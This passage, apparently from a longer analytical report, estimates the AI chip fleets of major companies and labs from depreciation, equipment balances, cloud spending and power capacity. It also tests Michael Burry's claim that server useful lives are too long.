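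Meta publishes both its server balance and its server depreciation, so the method can be tested on real figures. In January 2025, Meta extended the useful life of certain servers and network assets to 5.5 years, which it expected to cut that year's depreciation on equipment already in service by about $2.9 billion (Meta, 2025). The actual reduction was $2.92 billion, according to the annual report quoted by Hudson Labs.

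Multiplying Meta's 2025 server depreciation of $13.4 billion by the old five-year useful life gives $67 billion of equipment. The average balance was $83.2 billion, so the estimate is about a fifth too low. Using 5.5 years gives $73.7 billion, which is still 11% too low.

The size of Meta's saving suggests that it had been depreciating some servers over less than five years. If all $68.4 billion of equipment in service at the end of 2024 had been two years old and depreciated over five years, the change would have saved only about $2.0 billion. A much older fleet could explain a larger saving, but Meta's server balance had doubled in the previous two years, so at least half of the equipment by cost was less than two years old. Hudson Labs quotes Meta's earlier range as four to five years. Extending a server's life from four years to 5.5 would have saved far more than extending it from five.

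The effect of the change fades as new servers replace old ones, which probably explains much of the fall in Meta's implied life from 6.5 years to 5.8. This fading also distorts growth rates. Meta's server depreciation was 67% higher in the March 2026 quarter than a year earlier, but its server balance at the start of the quarter was only 43% higher. An analyst who used depreciation growth to estimate equipment growth would have overstated equipment growth, even though the life assumption was the same in both quarters.

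One-off charges cause errors in the opposite direction. When Amazon decided to retire some equipment early, it recorded about $920 million of accelerated depreciation and related charges, according to Cooper. An analyst who treated that sum as ordinary depreciation on a five-year life would have added $4.6 billion to their estimate of Amazon's equipment, even though the charges came from retiring equipment.

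### How old is the equipment?

Net property divided by gross property shows what fraction of the original cost the company has yet to depreciate. Under straight-line depreciation with no resale value, it also gives a rough average age, weighted by cost:

average age ≈ useful life × (1 − net ÷ gross)

A ratio of 60% on a five-year life, for example, means that the equipment is about two years old. The calculation again has to leave out land and construction in progress. The difference is large for Meta:

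| | December 2024 | December 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net ÷ gross, all property | 74% | 75% | 76% |
| Net ÷ gross, without land and construction in progress | 68% | 68% | 68% |

The upper row suggests that Meta's property was getting newer. The lower row shows no change, so the apparent improvement came from unfinished projects.

To find the age of the servers alone, an analyst has to guess how much of the accumulated depreciation belongs to buildings and other assets. If Meta had written off 10–30% of the cost of those assets by March 2026, it had written off 34–50% of the cost of its servers. On a 5.5-year life, the average dollar of server equipment would be 1.9–2.7 years old. The changes in useful life make this estimate less precise. Fully depreciated servers would too, because the formula treats them as 5.5 years old even if they are older.

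Past balances provide a firmer check, because equipment already in service at the end of 2023 can't have cost more than the total on the books at that date. Any amount above that total in a later balance must be newer equipment. Stock Analysis on Net's *Analysis of Property, Plant and Equipment* gives the balances for 2020 to 2023.

| Date | Meta's server balance | Minimum share of the March 2026 balance added since |
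|---|---|---|
| End of 2020 | $20.5 billion | 81% |
| End of 2021 | $25.6 billion | 76% |
| End of 2022 | $34.3 billion | 68% |
| End of 2023 | $46.8 billion | 56% |
| End of 2024 | $68.4 billion | 35% |
| End of 2025 | $98.0 billion | 7% |

These figures are minimums because Meta has also replaced some of its older servers. So at least 56% of the equipment by cost was no more than two and a quarter years old in March 2026, whatever useful life Meta chose for depreciation.

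The computing power that a server balance represents depends on the age of the chips. At Epoch AI's midpoint chip prices, $1 billion spent on H100s in 2024 bought about 35,000 H100e, while $1 billion spent on B200s bought about 67,000. Two companies with equal server balances could therefore differ almost twofold in computing power if one had bought its chips a generation earlier.

### What the server line mixes together

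Meta reports servers and network assets as one figure, so the implied life is an average across equipment that may last for different lengths of time. Suppose a company has $80 billion of servers with a five-year life and $20 billion of network equipment with an eight-year life. It charges $16 billion a year on the servers and $2.5 billion on the network equipment, so the combined implied life is 5.4 years. If the company bought more network equipment, the implied life would rise even if it kept its servers for just as long.

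Alphabet's figures are even less precise. Its technical infrastructure grew from $141.9 billion to $203.7 billion during 2025, and servers and network equipment made up approximately 60% of it at both the start and end of the year, according to the table on edgar.tools. That implies servers and network equipment grew by $37 billion. But if "approximately 60%" can mean anything from 57.5% to 62.5%, the growth could have been between $28 billion and $46 billion. At $45,000 per chip, that range is equivalent to almost 400,000 chips.

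US accounting rules allow this mixing even among the parts of a single machine. International rules require a company to depreciate a part separately if its cost is significant relative to the whole. US rules don't, and Cooper considers this a more important problem than whether companies have chosen useful lives honestly.

For example, a hypothetical AI system might cost $45,000, with $30,000 for an accelerator that the company expects to replace after four years and $15,000 for casing, cables and power equipment that should last ten. Depreciating the parts separately gives a charge of $7,500 + $1,500, or $9,000 a year, for the first four years. Using a single life of 5.5 years for the whole system lowers that charge to about $8,200 a year and hides the fact that two thirds of the cost is in the part the company expects to replace first.

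Component accounting wouldn't necessarily reveal the number of accelerators, because a company can calculate depreciation part by part and still publish one total. International rules would help more with tracking changes in the equipment balance, because they require companies to publish the additions, disposals and depreciation for each class of property. An outsider wouldn't need to work backward from accumulated depreciation.

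### Rebuilding a fleet year by year

Rajgopal used public data to reconstruct Meta's fleet. He chose Meta partly because it doesn't rent computing power to outsiders, which makes its numbers easier to interpret. He says his assumptions are in a public spreadsheet.

To rebuild a fleet by vintage, meaning the year in which the company bought the equipment or put it into service, an analyst needs four inputs:

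chips left from a vintage = cost of equipment × accelerator share ÷ full price per chip × fraction not yet retired

Meta's accounts give a reasonable estimate of the first input, but the others have to come from elsewhere. Meta put $30–34 billion of servers and network equipment into service in 2025. If accelerators and the systems around them made up 75% of that, at $45,000 per chip, the equipment added that year includes 490,000 to 560,000 chips. A share of 65% to 85% widens the range to 430,000–630,000. The retirement assumption hardly affects the estimate for such recent equipment, but it greatly affects estimates for servers bought in 2020 or 2021, because Meta doesn't disclose which years' equipment it retires.

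Rajgopal warns against using the age of a fleet to settle three different questions at once: whether the company depreciates its chips over too many years, whether it spends enough to keep up with its rivals, and whether the investment earns more than it costs to fund. Evidence that a 2021 chip still runs doesn't answer any of them by itself. A company can depreciate a chip over a sensible period and still have made a bad investment in it.

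One quarter's accounts reveal little about how much a company must spend to maintain its position. Investors often use depreciation to estimate that spending, which Rajgopal says works when technology is stable and prices are steady. Meta charged $5.7 billion of depreciation in the March 2026 quarter, but the equipment it retired had probably cost only about $1.5 billion. Most of its equipment was too new to replace, so the accounts don't yet include the cost of replacing the chips it bought in 2024 and 2025.

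Buying the same computing power again may also cost much less than the original chips did. Rajgopal calls the price of buying the same capability today "replacement value", and notes that book values overstate what old capacity is worth when the cost of computing falls quickly. At Epoch AI's prices, B200s costing about $530 million have the same peak speed as H100s that cost $1 billion in 2024. If depreciated over 5.5 years, those H100s would still have a book value of more than $600 million after two years. This comparison leaves out servers and networking, and new chips may need new buildings, power and cooling.

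A US accounting standard issued in 2024, ASU 2024-03, will require public companies to break down each main expense line in their notes, including how much of it is depreciation. Meta would have to show how much depreciation it counts under research and development and how much under the cost of running its services. That could give a rough idea of how it divides its equipment between the two, but the standard doesn't require companies to report accelerators separately or disclose how many chips they have.

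Rajgopal wants Meta to publish a fleet table that investors can audit. The most useful version for counting chips would list the number of chips in each vintage, their original cost, the depreciation charged so far, and how many are waiting for installation, running or retired. Anyone could then divide the cost by the number of chips to find the average price Meta paid, which may give companies a reason to resist publishing such a table.

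## How many of the chips a company owns are running, and how many does it rent?

Sellers' revenue and equipment balances both lead to an estimate of the chips a company owns. To get from there to the chips it can use, an analyst has to remove those that aren't running yet and adjust for rentals:

chips available = chips owned × operational share − chips rented to others + running chips rented from others

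The operational share is the fraction of a company's own chips that are running. Outsiders estimate it from the deployment lag, the time between when a seller books a chip's sale and when the chip starts running in a data center.

### The time between sale and use

Because Nvidia often books a sale when GPUs reach a server maker, the lag includes assembly and shipping as well as installation. Epoch AI notes that there is little detailed evidence on how long these steps take. The most useful evidence comes from CoreWeave, which disclosed in May 2025 that it took about three months after delivery to start earning money from hardware. By late 2025 it had cut that to weeks. These figures exclude the time the chips spent with the server maker. Epoch AI assumes a total lag of between half a quarter and two quarters, with a median of one quarter.

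Even a short lag between the sale of chips and their use matters when fleets grow quickly. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that cumulative sales worldwide reached about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. With a one-quarter lag, only the 16 million sold by the end of September would have been running by then, and with a two-quarter lag, only 12 million.

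The same reasoning gives the operational share of one company's fleet:

operational share = fleet owned one lag earlier ÷ fleet owned now

If the fleet grows at a steady rate, this equals g^(−lag ÷ 4), where g is the annual growth factor and the lag is in quarters. Google's fleet grew from 1.36 million to 4.98 million H100e during 2025, so g is 3.66. A one-quarter lag gives 3.66^(−1/4), or 0.72.

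| | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Owned, end of 2024 | 1.36 million H100e | 0.83 million H100e |
| Owned, end of 2025 | 4.98 million H100e | 2.31 million H100e |
| Operational share, half-quarter lag | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Operational share, one-quarter lag | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Operational share, two-quarter lag | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Epoch AI's median and range | 0.69 (0.55–0.87) | 0.75 (0.62–0.90) |

Google has the lower share because its fleet grew faster, not because it is slower at installing chips. Epoch AI applies the lag to its estimates of how each fleet grew during the year. Its medians are slightly below the steady-growth results, which suggests purchases were concentrated toward the end of 2025. If Google had added the same amount each quarter, a one-quarter lag would give a share of 0.82. For a fleet growing by 10% a year, the same lag would give a share of 0.98, and an analyst could ignore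 it.

These shares measure computing power. The share of chips running is probably higher, because the chips not yet running are usually the newest and fastest. Suppose a company runs 1 million H100s and has just received 400,000 Blackwells, each worth 2.5 H100e, that it has not yet turned on. Then 71% of its chips are running, but only half of its computing power is.

Epoch AI estimates that Google had about 3.4 million H100e running at the end of 2025 and Meta had about 1.7 million. Google had another 1.6 million H100e that it had bought but not yet started, which was almost as much as OpenAI's entire capacity.

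Meta's accounts allow a rough check. Its 0.6 million idle H100e would be about 240,000 Blackwells, which would cost $11 billion at a full price of $45,000 each. That fits easily within the $50.5 billion of construction in progress that Meta reported at the end of 2025. But a two-quarter lag would imply about $17 billion of idle chips, which also fits, so the lag can't be determined from this balance. Some of the chips may also have been with server makers and not yet on Meta's books.

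### Stored chips and buildings without power

Assuming a typical lag between delivery and use can make an estimate badly wrong when a problem affects the whole industry. In early 2025, overheating in Nvidia's GB200 racks reportedly delayed many installations for months, even after cloud companies had received the servers. A power shortage can have the same effect, because servers can't run until their building has electricity. Chips then pile up in storage after the seller has booked the revenue.

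Epoch AI argues that a severe backlog of uninstalled chips can't stay hidden for long. Buyers may stockpile chips for a while to secure their supply, but eventually they will stop paying for hardware they can't install, and the seller's revenue will suffer. Strong sales are evidence that buyers installed the chips they bought earlier. Nvidia's data-center revenue more than doubled in the year to October 2026, so a large backlog at the end of 2025 seems unlikely. The argument only works in hindsight, so it can't rule out a backlog of chips sold in the past few months.

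Using one lag for every chip also introduces an error. Epoch AI gives the extreme example of a fleet in which two thirds of new chips wait a year and the rest start at once. If the fleet triples every year, the share running is:

1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/3 = 5/9, or 56%

Applying a one-year lag to every chip would put the share of owned chips that are running at 33%. Using the correct average lag of eight months would still give only 48%. A single average lag underestimates the share because, in a growing fleet, the most recent deliveries are the largest, and it leaves out the chips in them that start immediately.

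For xAI, now called SpaceXAI, Epoch AI avoids the lag by counting chips in data centers that it believes are already running. Most of them are at Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, two campuses near Memphis, Tennessee. By the end of 2025, Colossus 1 was complete and the first 110,000 GPUs at Colossus 2 were running, for a total of 554,000 H100e. Another 110,000 GPUs came online by April 2026. Epoch AI estimates a one-in-three chance that any of these were running on December 31. If all of them were, the total would be 50% higher.

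Air Street Press's *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) also tracks the status of Nvidia GPUs directly, dividing them into "Deployed", "Installing" and "Announced". This method works best for large, well-documented sites. An estimate based on a seller's revenue also covers chips in data centers that nobody has reported on.

### What a renter's accounts show

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, so capital spending and equipment balances can't be used to estimate how many they use. Anthropic published detailed accounts in October 2026, when it filed to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that the company spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of the year. Even if all of that had gone on AI systems at $45,000 per chip, it would have bought fewer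 than 11,000 chips, or about 27,000 H100e, but Anthropic was already using more than a million H100e at the end of 2025.

Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense over the same six months was $8.9 billion, 18 times its capital spending. That expense is a better starting point for an estimate because it covers capacity Anthropic used.

Commitments are much larger but are mostly for capacity that doesn't exist yet. At the end of June, Anthropic had signed $321.4 billion of leases that hadn't started. By November, its purchase and lease obligations totaled $900.9 billion, of which only $70.7 billion was due in the year from October 2026, according to *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026). The total was $895.4 billion in an earlier version of the filing, and *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that about $213.8 billion of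 that amount could still fall through, for example if a supplier fails to raise money or get permits.

OpenAI's plans need the same caution. Its planned compute spending rose from about $600 billion in February 2026 to $856 billion in July, according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026). Deutscher (2026) reports in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* that OpenAI leased the campus from a SoftBank company in August. Ten gigawatts is more than five times the power of all the data centers OpenAI used at the end of 2025, but a lease doesn't show when the chips will arrive.

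Anthropic's own capital spending may become more informative. Under a program called Anthropic Direct, it leases chips itself and has partners run them in dedicated buildings, the first of which opened in 2026. It expects capital spending and lease obligations to make up a growing share of its compute investment.

### Converting a cloud bill into chips

For a company that rents, an analyst can divide its cloud spending by the cost of renting one chip for a year:

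chips rented = yearly cloud spending ÷ (price per chip-hour × 8,760)

There are 8,760 hours in a year. If the price is per H100e-hour, the result is in H100e.

Epoch AI uses this method for Anthropic at the end of 2024. Anthropic reportedly spent $2.5 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025. Because spending was rising, the annual rate at the end of December 2024 was higher than the year's total, and Epoch AI puts it at $3.58 billion. At $1.95 per H100e-hour, this gives 3.58 billion ÷ (1.95 × 8,760 hours), or about 209,000 H100e.

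OpenAI's reported bill was $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. If it grew at a steady rate, OpenAI was spending about $24.4 billion a year by the end of 2025. Dividing that by different prices gives:

| Price per H100e-hour | OpenAI's capacity, end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| $1.30 | 2.14 million H100e |
| $1.50 | 1.86 million H100e |
| $1.70 | 1.64 million H100e |
| $2.00 | 1.39 million H100e |

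Epoch AI's median for this method is 1.64 million H100e, which corresponds to a price of about $1.70. Using the 2025 total of $16.3 billion at that price would give only 1.09 million, a third less, because the total reflects the average fleet over the year, not the much larger fleet in December.

The rental price is hard to estimate. In August 2025, SemiAnalysis found long-term rental prices of $1.30 an hour for an H100 and $3.30 an hour for a GB200, which is also about $1.30 per H100e-hour. Companies with older contracts may pay more, and a cloud bill can include storage and other services besides chips.

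### Comparing OpenAI's spending with its power

OpenAI is the only one of the large AI developers that has published its capacity in units of power, which provides a separate estimate. It had 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and an estimated 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts this into chips using the IT power of each GPU, meaning the peak electricity draw of the GPU and its share of the server and other computing equipment, without cooling:

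| | IT power per GPU | H100e per GPU | H100e per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 1,453 watts | 1.00 | 688 |
| GB200 | 2,090 watts | 2.53 | 1,211 |

OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts would have powered 1.3 million H100e if it had used only H100s, or 2.3 million if it had used only GB200s. Epoch AI assumes that the mix of chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia sold, shifted by the deployment lag, and gets a median of 1.74 million. A longer lag lowers this estimate because fewer of the chips OpenAI added in 2025 would have been Blackwells.

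| OpenAI's capacity | Cloud-spending method | Power method |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 506,000 H100e (297,000–773,000) | 384,000 H100e (276,000–485,000) |
| End of 2025 | 1.64 million H100e (1.14–2.41 million) | 1.74 million H100e (1.24–2.17 million) |

The two medians for 2025 differ by 6%. This agreement meaningfully supports both estimates, since one depends on a reported bill and rental prices and the other on electricity and chip specifications. But the ranges are far wider than 6%, and for 2024 the spending method gives a result 32% higher than the power method, so the close match in 2025 is partly luck. Epoch AI prefers the power method because OpenAI published the year-end figures itself.

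The power figure is also uncertain because OpenAI didn't specify whether it included cooling and other building loads. Epoch AI gives a 90% chance that it covers only IT equipment. If it covers the whole building, OpenAI may have had little more than 1 million H100e, well below the estimate from its cloud bill.

Both estimates probably leave out computers that Microsoft uses to offer OpenAI's models to its own customers. Including them could raise the estimates by up to about 25%. OpenAI neither pays for these computers nor controls them, so whether to count them depends on how the total is defined. Anthropic does pay for the capacity that cloud companies use to sell its models, so its spending already includes the cost of that capacity.

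OpenAI's computing capacity will be harder to estimate at the end of 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute during the year. At $1.70 per H100e-hour, that would pay for an average of 3.4 million H100e, but Epoch AI reported in May that rental prices had risen by about 30% in 2026. If OpenAI paid 30% more for its whole fleet, the average would fall to 2.6 million. The chip mix used in the power method will also have to change, because OpenAI has signed deals to use AMD's GPUs, Amazon's Trainium and its own chip. A megawatt of Trainium2 provides about 38% less computing power than a megawatt of GB200s.

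### Why the two methods disagree about Anthropic

Anthropic's cloud bill in 2025 was 42% of OpenAI's, but OpenAI told investors in a memo that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of power, or 74% of OpenAI's total. Epoch AI uses the power figure to estimate that Anthropic had 1.19 million H100 equivalents (H100e) at the end of 2025. Anthropic would have had only about 720,000 if its cloud spending had grown steadily to an annual rate of about $10.8 billion by then and it had paid $1.70 per H100e-hour.

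Anthropic would have had to pay around $1.03 per H100e-hour for the two estimates to match. That price is possible because Anthropic relies heavily on TPUs and Trainium chips, which are cheaper than Nvidia's. Its spending may also have risen sharply late in the year. But the power figure comes from a competitor, which had a reason to make Anthropic look small to investors.

The campuses that Amazon built for Anthropic are evidence for the higher estimate. Epoch AI thinks they supplied 500,000 to 700,000 H100e of Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025. A total of 720,000 would leave only 20,000 to 220,000 H100e for all the Nvidia GPUs and TPUs that Anthropic also rented, which seems too little.

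In 2026 the price problem got worse. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense reached $9.86 billion in the September quarter, according to Cape Fear Advisors. That included $5.0 billion of short-term capacity, which Anthropic said cost significantly more than its long-term contracts. The extra cost was one reason Anthropic swung to a $567 million operating loss. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) also reports this swing.

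Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for 110,000 GPUs from October 2026. If the GPUs are Blackwells, as Epoch AI presumes, that is about $4.50 per H100e-hour, more than three times the long-term price a year earlier.

If Anthropic also paid $4.50 for its short-term capacity and $1.70 for everything else, the September quarter's spending would correspond to about 1.8 million H100e. Applying $1.70 to the whole bill would give 2.6 million, which is 46% too high. The increase in computing power may therefore be much smaller than it appears from the higher bill.

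### When two companies claim the same chip

A cloud company may count a rented chip in its fleet while its customer counts the same chip in its own capacity. Each figure can be correct, but adding them counts the chip twice. If an analyst added the 2.9 million H100e used by OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2025 to the 20 million sold worldwide, the total would be almost 15% too high.

To avoid this, Epoch AI's *FAQ* assigns rented chips to the cloud company, not the developer, in its ownership figures. Air Street Press follows the same rule for GPUs. Epoch AI keeps a separate database of who uses the chips, and the two sets of figures should never be added together.

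The user of a chip can change quickly even when the owner doesn't. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month to rent all of Colossus 1, about 280,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2. SpaceX still owned the chips, but its own AI developer, SpaceXAI, could no longer use them. Epoch AI estimates that SpaceX had about 1.4 million H100e in mid-2026, leaving around 1.1 million for SpaceXAI. The GPUs for Google reduce that by roughly another 280,000 from October, although SpaceX is also expanding Colossus 2.

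Further deals brought Anthropic's possible spending with SpaceX to $120.5 billion through 2029, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). But Anthropic may not keep the capacity that long, because either company can end the agreements on 90 days' notice once initial periods end in January and March 2027, as Cape Fear Advisors notes.

Even three companies can claim the same chip, as when Microsoft rents capacity from CoreWeave and provides it to its own customers. CoreWeave's largest customer, almost certainly Microsoft, provided 45% of its roughly $2 billion of revenue in the March 2026 quarter. That is $3.6 billion a year, enough to rent 205,000 to 274,000 H100e at $1.50–2.00 per H100e-hour. A count based on Microsoft's purchases would miss this capacity, while a count based on what Microsoft offers customers would include chips that also count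 as part of CoreWeave's fleet.

Joint ventures raise a different problem because they divide ownership. Suppose the Hyperion venture, in which Meta has a 20% stake, bought 100,000 chips for Meta's use. An analyst could assign Meta all 100,000 because it controls them, or 20,000 based on its stake. Meta's property accounts, however, would show none. If the venture owned only the buildings and Meta bought the chips itself, all 100,000 would appear in Meta's accounts.

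Companies set up to own chips can be harder still to trace. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, reports that Broadcom guarantees $29 billion of the debt of one such company, which leases TPUs to Anthropic, and that the details are spread over four other companies' filings. Forkast reports a preliminary $36 billion follow-on deal with the same structure.

### How much of Google's fleet DeepMind can use

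Google DeepMind has no cloud bill or published power figure, so Epoch AI has to estimate what share of Google's running fleet DeepMind gets. Alphabet's finance chief said about half of the company's machine-learning capacity went to Google Cloud in 2025. DeepMind doesn't necessarily get the other half, because Google Cloud runs DeepMind's Gemini models for business customers and the rest of Google also uses AI chips for search and advertising.

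Epoch AI counts the chips that run DeepMind's models as well as those it uses for research:

DeepMind's share = Cloud's share × DeepMind's part of Cloud + rest of Google's share × DeepMind's part of the rest

With Epoch AI's medians, DeepMind's share is 0.50 × 0.35 + 0.50 × 0.57, or 46%. That is about 1.58 million of the 3.42 million H100e running, or less than a third of what Google owns. The estimate ranges from 1.0 million to 2.5 million.

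The 35% is partly a guess based on DeepMind's competitors. Anthropic probably sold more AI to businesses than Google did, but used fewer than 1 million H100e to run all its models. Gemini's business customers therefore probably needed less than half of Google Cloud's capacity.

The 57% is based partly on an expense line called "Alphabet-level activities", which is mostly AI research and development. It came to $16.8 billion in 2025, not far below OpenAI's $19 billion of research and development costs. OpenAI used about 900,000 H100e for research, and DeepMind's TPUs are cheaper, so DeepMind could plausibly have used as many or more. But the line also includes staff, data and some legal costs, and the share spent on computing is unknown.

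SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepMind's training alone took roughly 40% of Google's capacity. That is hard to reconcile with Google's own statement that about half goes to Cloud. Training doesn't count as Cloud use, so the two figures together would leave only about 10% for search, advertising and the consumer version of Gemini. The figures may be based on different measures, since Google didn't specify whether it was measuring power, money or computing speed.

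### How Meta divides its chips

Meta Superintelligence Labs, Meta's main AI division, shares the company's AI chips with recommender systems, which choose the posts and advertisements people see. Analysts suggested in mid-2025 that recommender systems used 50–60% of Meta's GPUs, and SemiAnalysis estimated that the AI division received about half of the capacity Meta added that year. Epoch AI's estimate of the division's share, which it calls "vibe-sy", has a median of 52% and a range of 33–81%.

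That gives the division about 890,000 H100e from Meta's own fleet. Epoch AI adds a median of 91,000 for rented chips, based on spending of $1.06 billion a year at $1.34 per H100e-hour. The rented number could have been zero, because several large contracts had barely started. Meta's known deals with Google, Oracle, CoreWeave and the neocloud Nebius would cost $7–8 billion a year at full size. At the same price per hour, $7.5 billion would rent about 640,000 H100e, more than a quarter of the fleet Meta owned at the end of 2025.

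Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for the end of 2025:

| Developer | Median, H100e | 90% range, H100e | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Published power capacity |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Share of Google's running fleet |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Power estimate from OpenAI |
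| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Share of Meta's running fleet, plus rentals |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Running data centers |

OpenAI may have had more computing power than DeepMind even though Google owned far more chips than any other company. The median estimates for the five developers add up to 6.1 million H100e, or 38% of the 16 million running worldwide under a one-quarter lag. With a two-quarter lag, the world total falls to 12 million, but the fleets that supply DeepMind and Meta's division also shrink. The five developers would then have about 5.6 million H100e, slightly less than half of the total.

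## Are five- and six-year server lives too long?

The number of chips a company has in service depends on how many it buys and how long it keeps them. Most large operators now assume a useful life of five or six years for servers. In November 2025, the investor Michael Burry accused the hyperscalers of overstating their profits by using useful lives that are far too long.

### What each company assumes

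Server lives were shorter at the start of the decade. Alphabet moved its servers from three years to four in 2021, and some network equipment from three years to five, according to Converge Digest. Larger changes followed:

| Company | Effective | Change in useful life | Pre-tax profit, first year | Net income, first year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | January 2022 | Servers 4 to 5 years, network equipment 5 to 6 | +$3.6 billion | +$2.8 billion |
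| Microsoft | July 2022 | Servers and network equipment 4 to 6 | +$3.7 billion | +$3.0 billion |
| Alphabet | January 2023 | Servers 4 to 6, network equipment to 6 | +$3.9 billion | +$3.0 billion |
| CoreWeave | January 2023 | Computing equipment 5 to 6 | +$0.02 billion | not stated |
| Amazon | January 2024 | Servers 5 to 6 | +$3.2 billion | +$2.5 billion |
| Meta | January 2025 | Most servers and network assets to 5.5, from 4–5 | +$2.9 billion | +$2.6 billion |
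| Amazon | January 2025 | Some servers and network equipment 6 to 5 | −$1.4 billion | −$1.0 billion |

The Microsoft figures come from Microsoft's *Financial Review* for fiscal 2023, and the Alphabet figures from Sumability's *Alphabet Earnings* (2024). Hudson Labs quotes Amazon's filings in *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes* and Meta's in *Meta's Server Useful Life Went 4 to 5 to 5.5 Years*. Cooper says Oracle has also lengthened its server lives.

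Annual reports filed in 2026 confirm the current lives. Alphabet generally depreciates servers and network equipment over six years (*Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements*), and CoreWeave (2026) uses six years for technology equipment. Meta still uses 5.5 years. Microsoft has used a range of two to six years since at least fiscal 2024.

Most companies that lengthened their server lives gave similar reasons. Microsoft credited software that let it run its equipment more efficiently, along with advances in technology. Amazon in 2022 and CoreWeave in 2023 both pointed to better hardware, software and data-center design. Meta said only that it had completed an assessment. When Amazon shortened some useful lives in 2025, its *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements* cited the faster pace of technology, "particularly in the area of artificial intelligence and machine learning". Meta lengthened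 its server lives in the same month.

Under its range, Microsoft could already be depreciating its accelerators over two or three years, but its accounts suggest that this can't be true of much of its equipment. Its servers, network equipment and software averaged about $174 billion at cost in the year to June 2026, and depreciation on all its property was $34.3 billion. Even if all of that depreciation were on servers, network equipment and software, their implied life would be 5.1 years, and excluding the depreciation on buildings would make it longer. However, the $174 billion probably includes equipment that wasn't yet in service, which makes the implied life longer than the actual one.

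Amazon's 2025 change indicates roughly how much of its equipment it expects to age quickly. The change raised depreciation by $217 million in the first quarter and $392 million in the third, and the full-year total implies about $0.5 billion in the fourth, a rate of $2 billion a year. Cutting the life of new equipment from six years to five raises the yearly charge by 1/5 − 1/6, or one thirtieth of the equipment's cost, so $2 billion a year corresponds to about $60 billion of equipment, or less if some of it was already a year or two old. Amazon had $172.5 billion of servers and networking equipment at the end of 2025, according to edgar.tools, so the shorter life applied to roughly a third of it at most. Much of that third is presumably AI hardware, given Amazon's reason for the change, but the company doesn't say.

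### Burry's claim

Burry argues that Nvidia releases new chips so quickly that the older ones have an economic life of only two or three years. He says companies that spread the cost over five or six years record too little depreciation in the early years. He estimated that the industry would understate depreciation by about $176 billion from 2026 to 2028, and called the practice "one of the more common frauds of the modern era".

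To see where such a number could come from, suppose a company buys $60 billion of servers at the start of 2026:

| Year | Charge, six-year life | Charge, three-year life | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $10 billion | $20 billion | +$10 billion |
| 2027 | $10 billion | $20 billion | +$10 billion |
| 2028 | $10 billion | $20 billion | +$10 billion |
| 2029 | $10 billion | $0 | −$10 billion |
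| 2030 | $10 billion | $0 | −$10 billion |
| 2031 | $10 billion | $0 | −$10 billion |
| Total | $60 billion | $60 billion | $0 |

If three years is the right life, the six-year assumption understates depreciation through 2028 by $30 billion, half of what the servers cost. The company still has to expense that $30 billion, and it records the amount as a loss if it scraps the servers at the end of 2028.

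Real companies buy equipment every year. If they buy the same amount in the middle of 2026, 2027 and 2028, then by the end of 2028 the three batches have been in service for 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5 years, or 4.5 years in total. The shortfall is:

understated depreciation = yearly purchases × 4.5 × (1 ÷ true life − 1 ÷ 6)

Burry's figure dates from late 2025, so a fair test should start with spending from around that time. During 2025, server and network balances grew by $59 billion at Amazon, $30 billion at Meta and roughly $37 billion at Alphabet. Microsoft's grew by $83 billion in the year to June 2026. Together, that is about $209 billion a year. IDC's *AI Infrastructure Spending Holds Near $90 Billion in Q1 2026* (2026) forecasts spending of $497 billion in 2026, but this covers all buyers worldwide.

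| True life | Understated depreciation, $209 billion a year | Understated depreciation, $497 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | $261 billion | $621 billion |
| 3 years | $157 billion | $373 billion |
| 4 years | $78 billion | $186 billion |
| 5 years | $31 billion | $75 billion |

The two-year results are lower than the formula gives, because the 2026 equipment would reach zero book value before the end of 2028.

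With purchases of $209 billion a year, a shortfall of $176 billion corresponds to a true life of about 2.8 years, which is within Burry's range. His arithmetic is therefore reasonable, and the disagreement is about the equipment's true life. The $209 billion is rough because it includes ordinary servers and leaves out Oracle and any equipment that replaced older machines. Some of the equipment also has a book life shorter than six years, which would reduce the shortfall.

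At IDC's level of worldwide spending, a true chip life of just over four years would produce Burry's total of $176 billion. Anyone who quotes that total in late 2026 therefore doesn't have to accept his estimate that chips last two to three years.

Equipment bought before 2026 changes the total only a little. A three-year life would raise the charges from 2026 to 2028 for servers bought in 2025, but it would remove the charges that a six-year life still adds for servers bought in 2022. These effects almost cancel out if we use the yearly growth of Meta's server balance as a rough guide to its purchases.

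The shortfall of $176 billion comes to about $59 billion a year before tax, spread across several companies. Microsoft alone reported net income of $133.7 billion in the year to June 2026. Correcting the shortfall would noticeably reduce the hyperscalers' profits without eliminating them.

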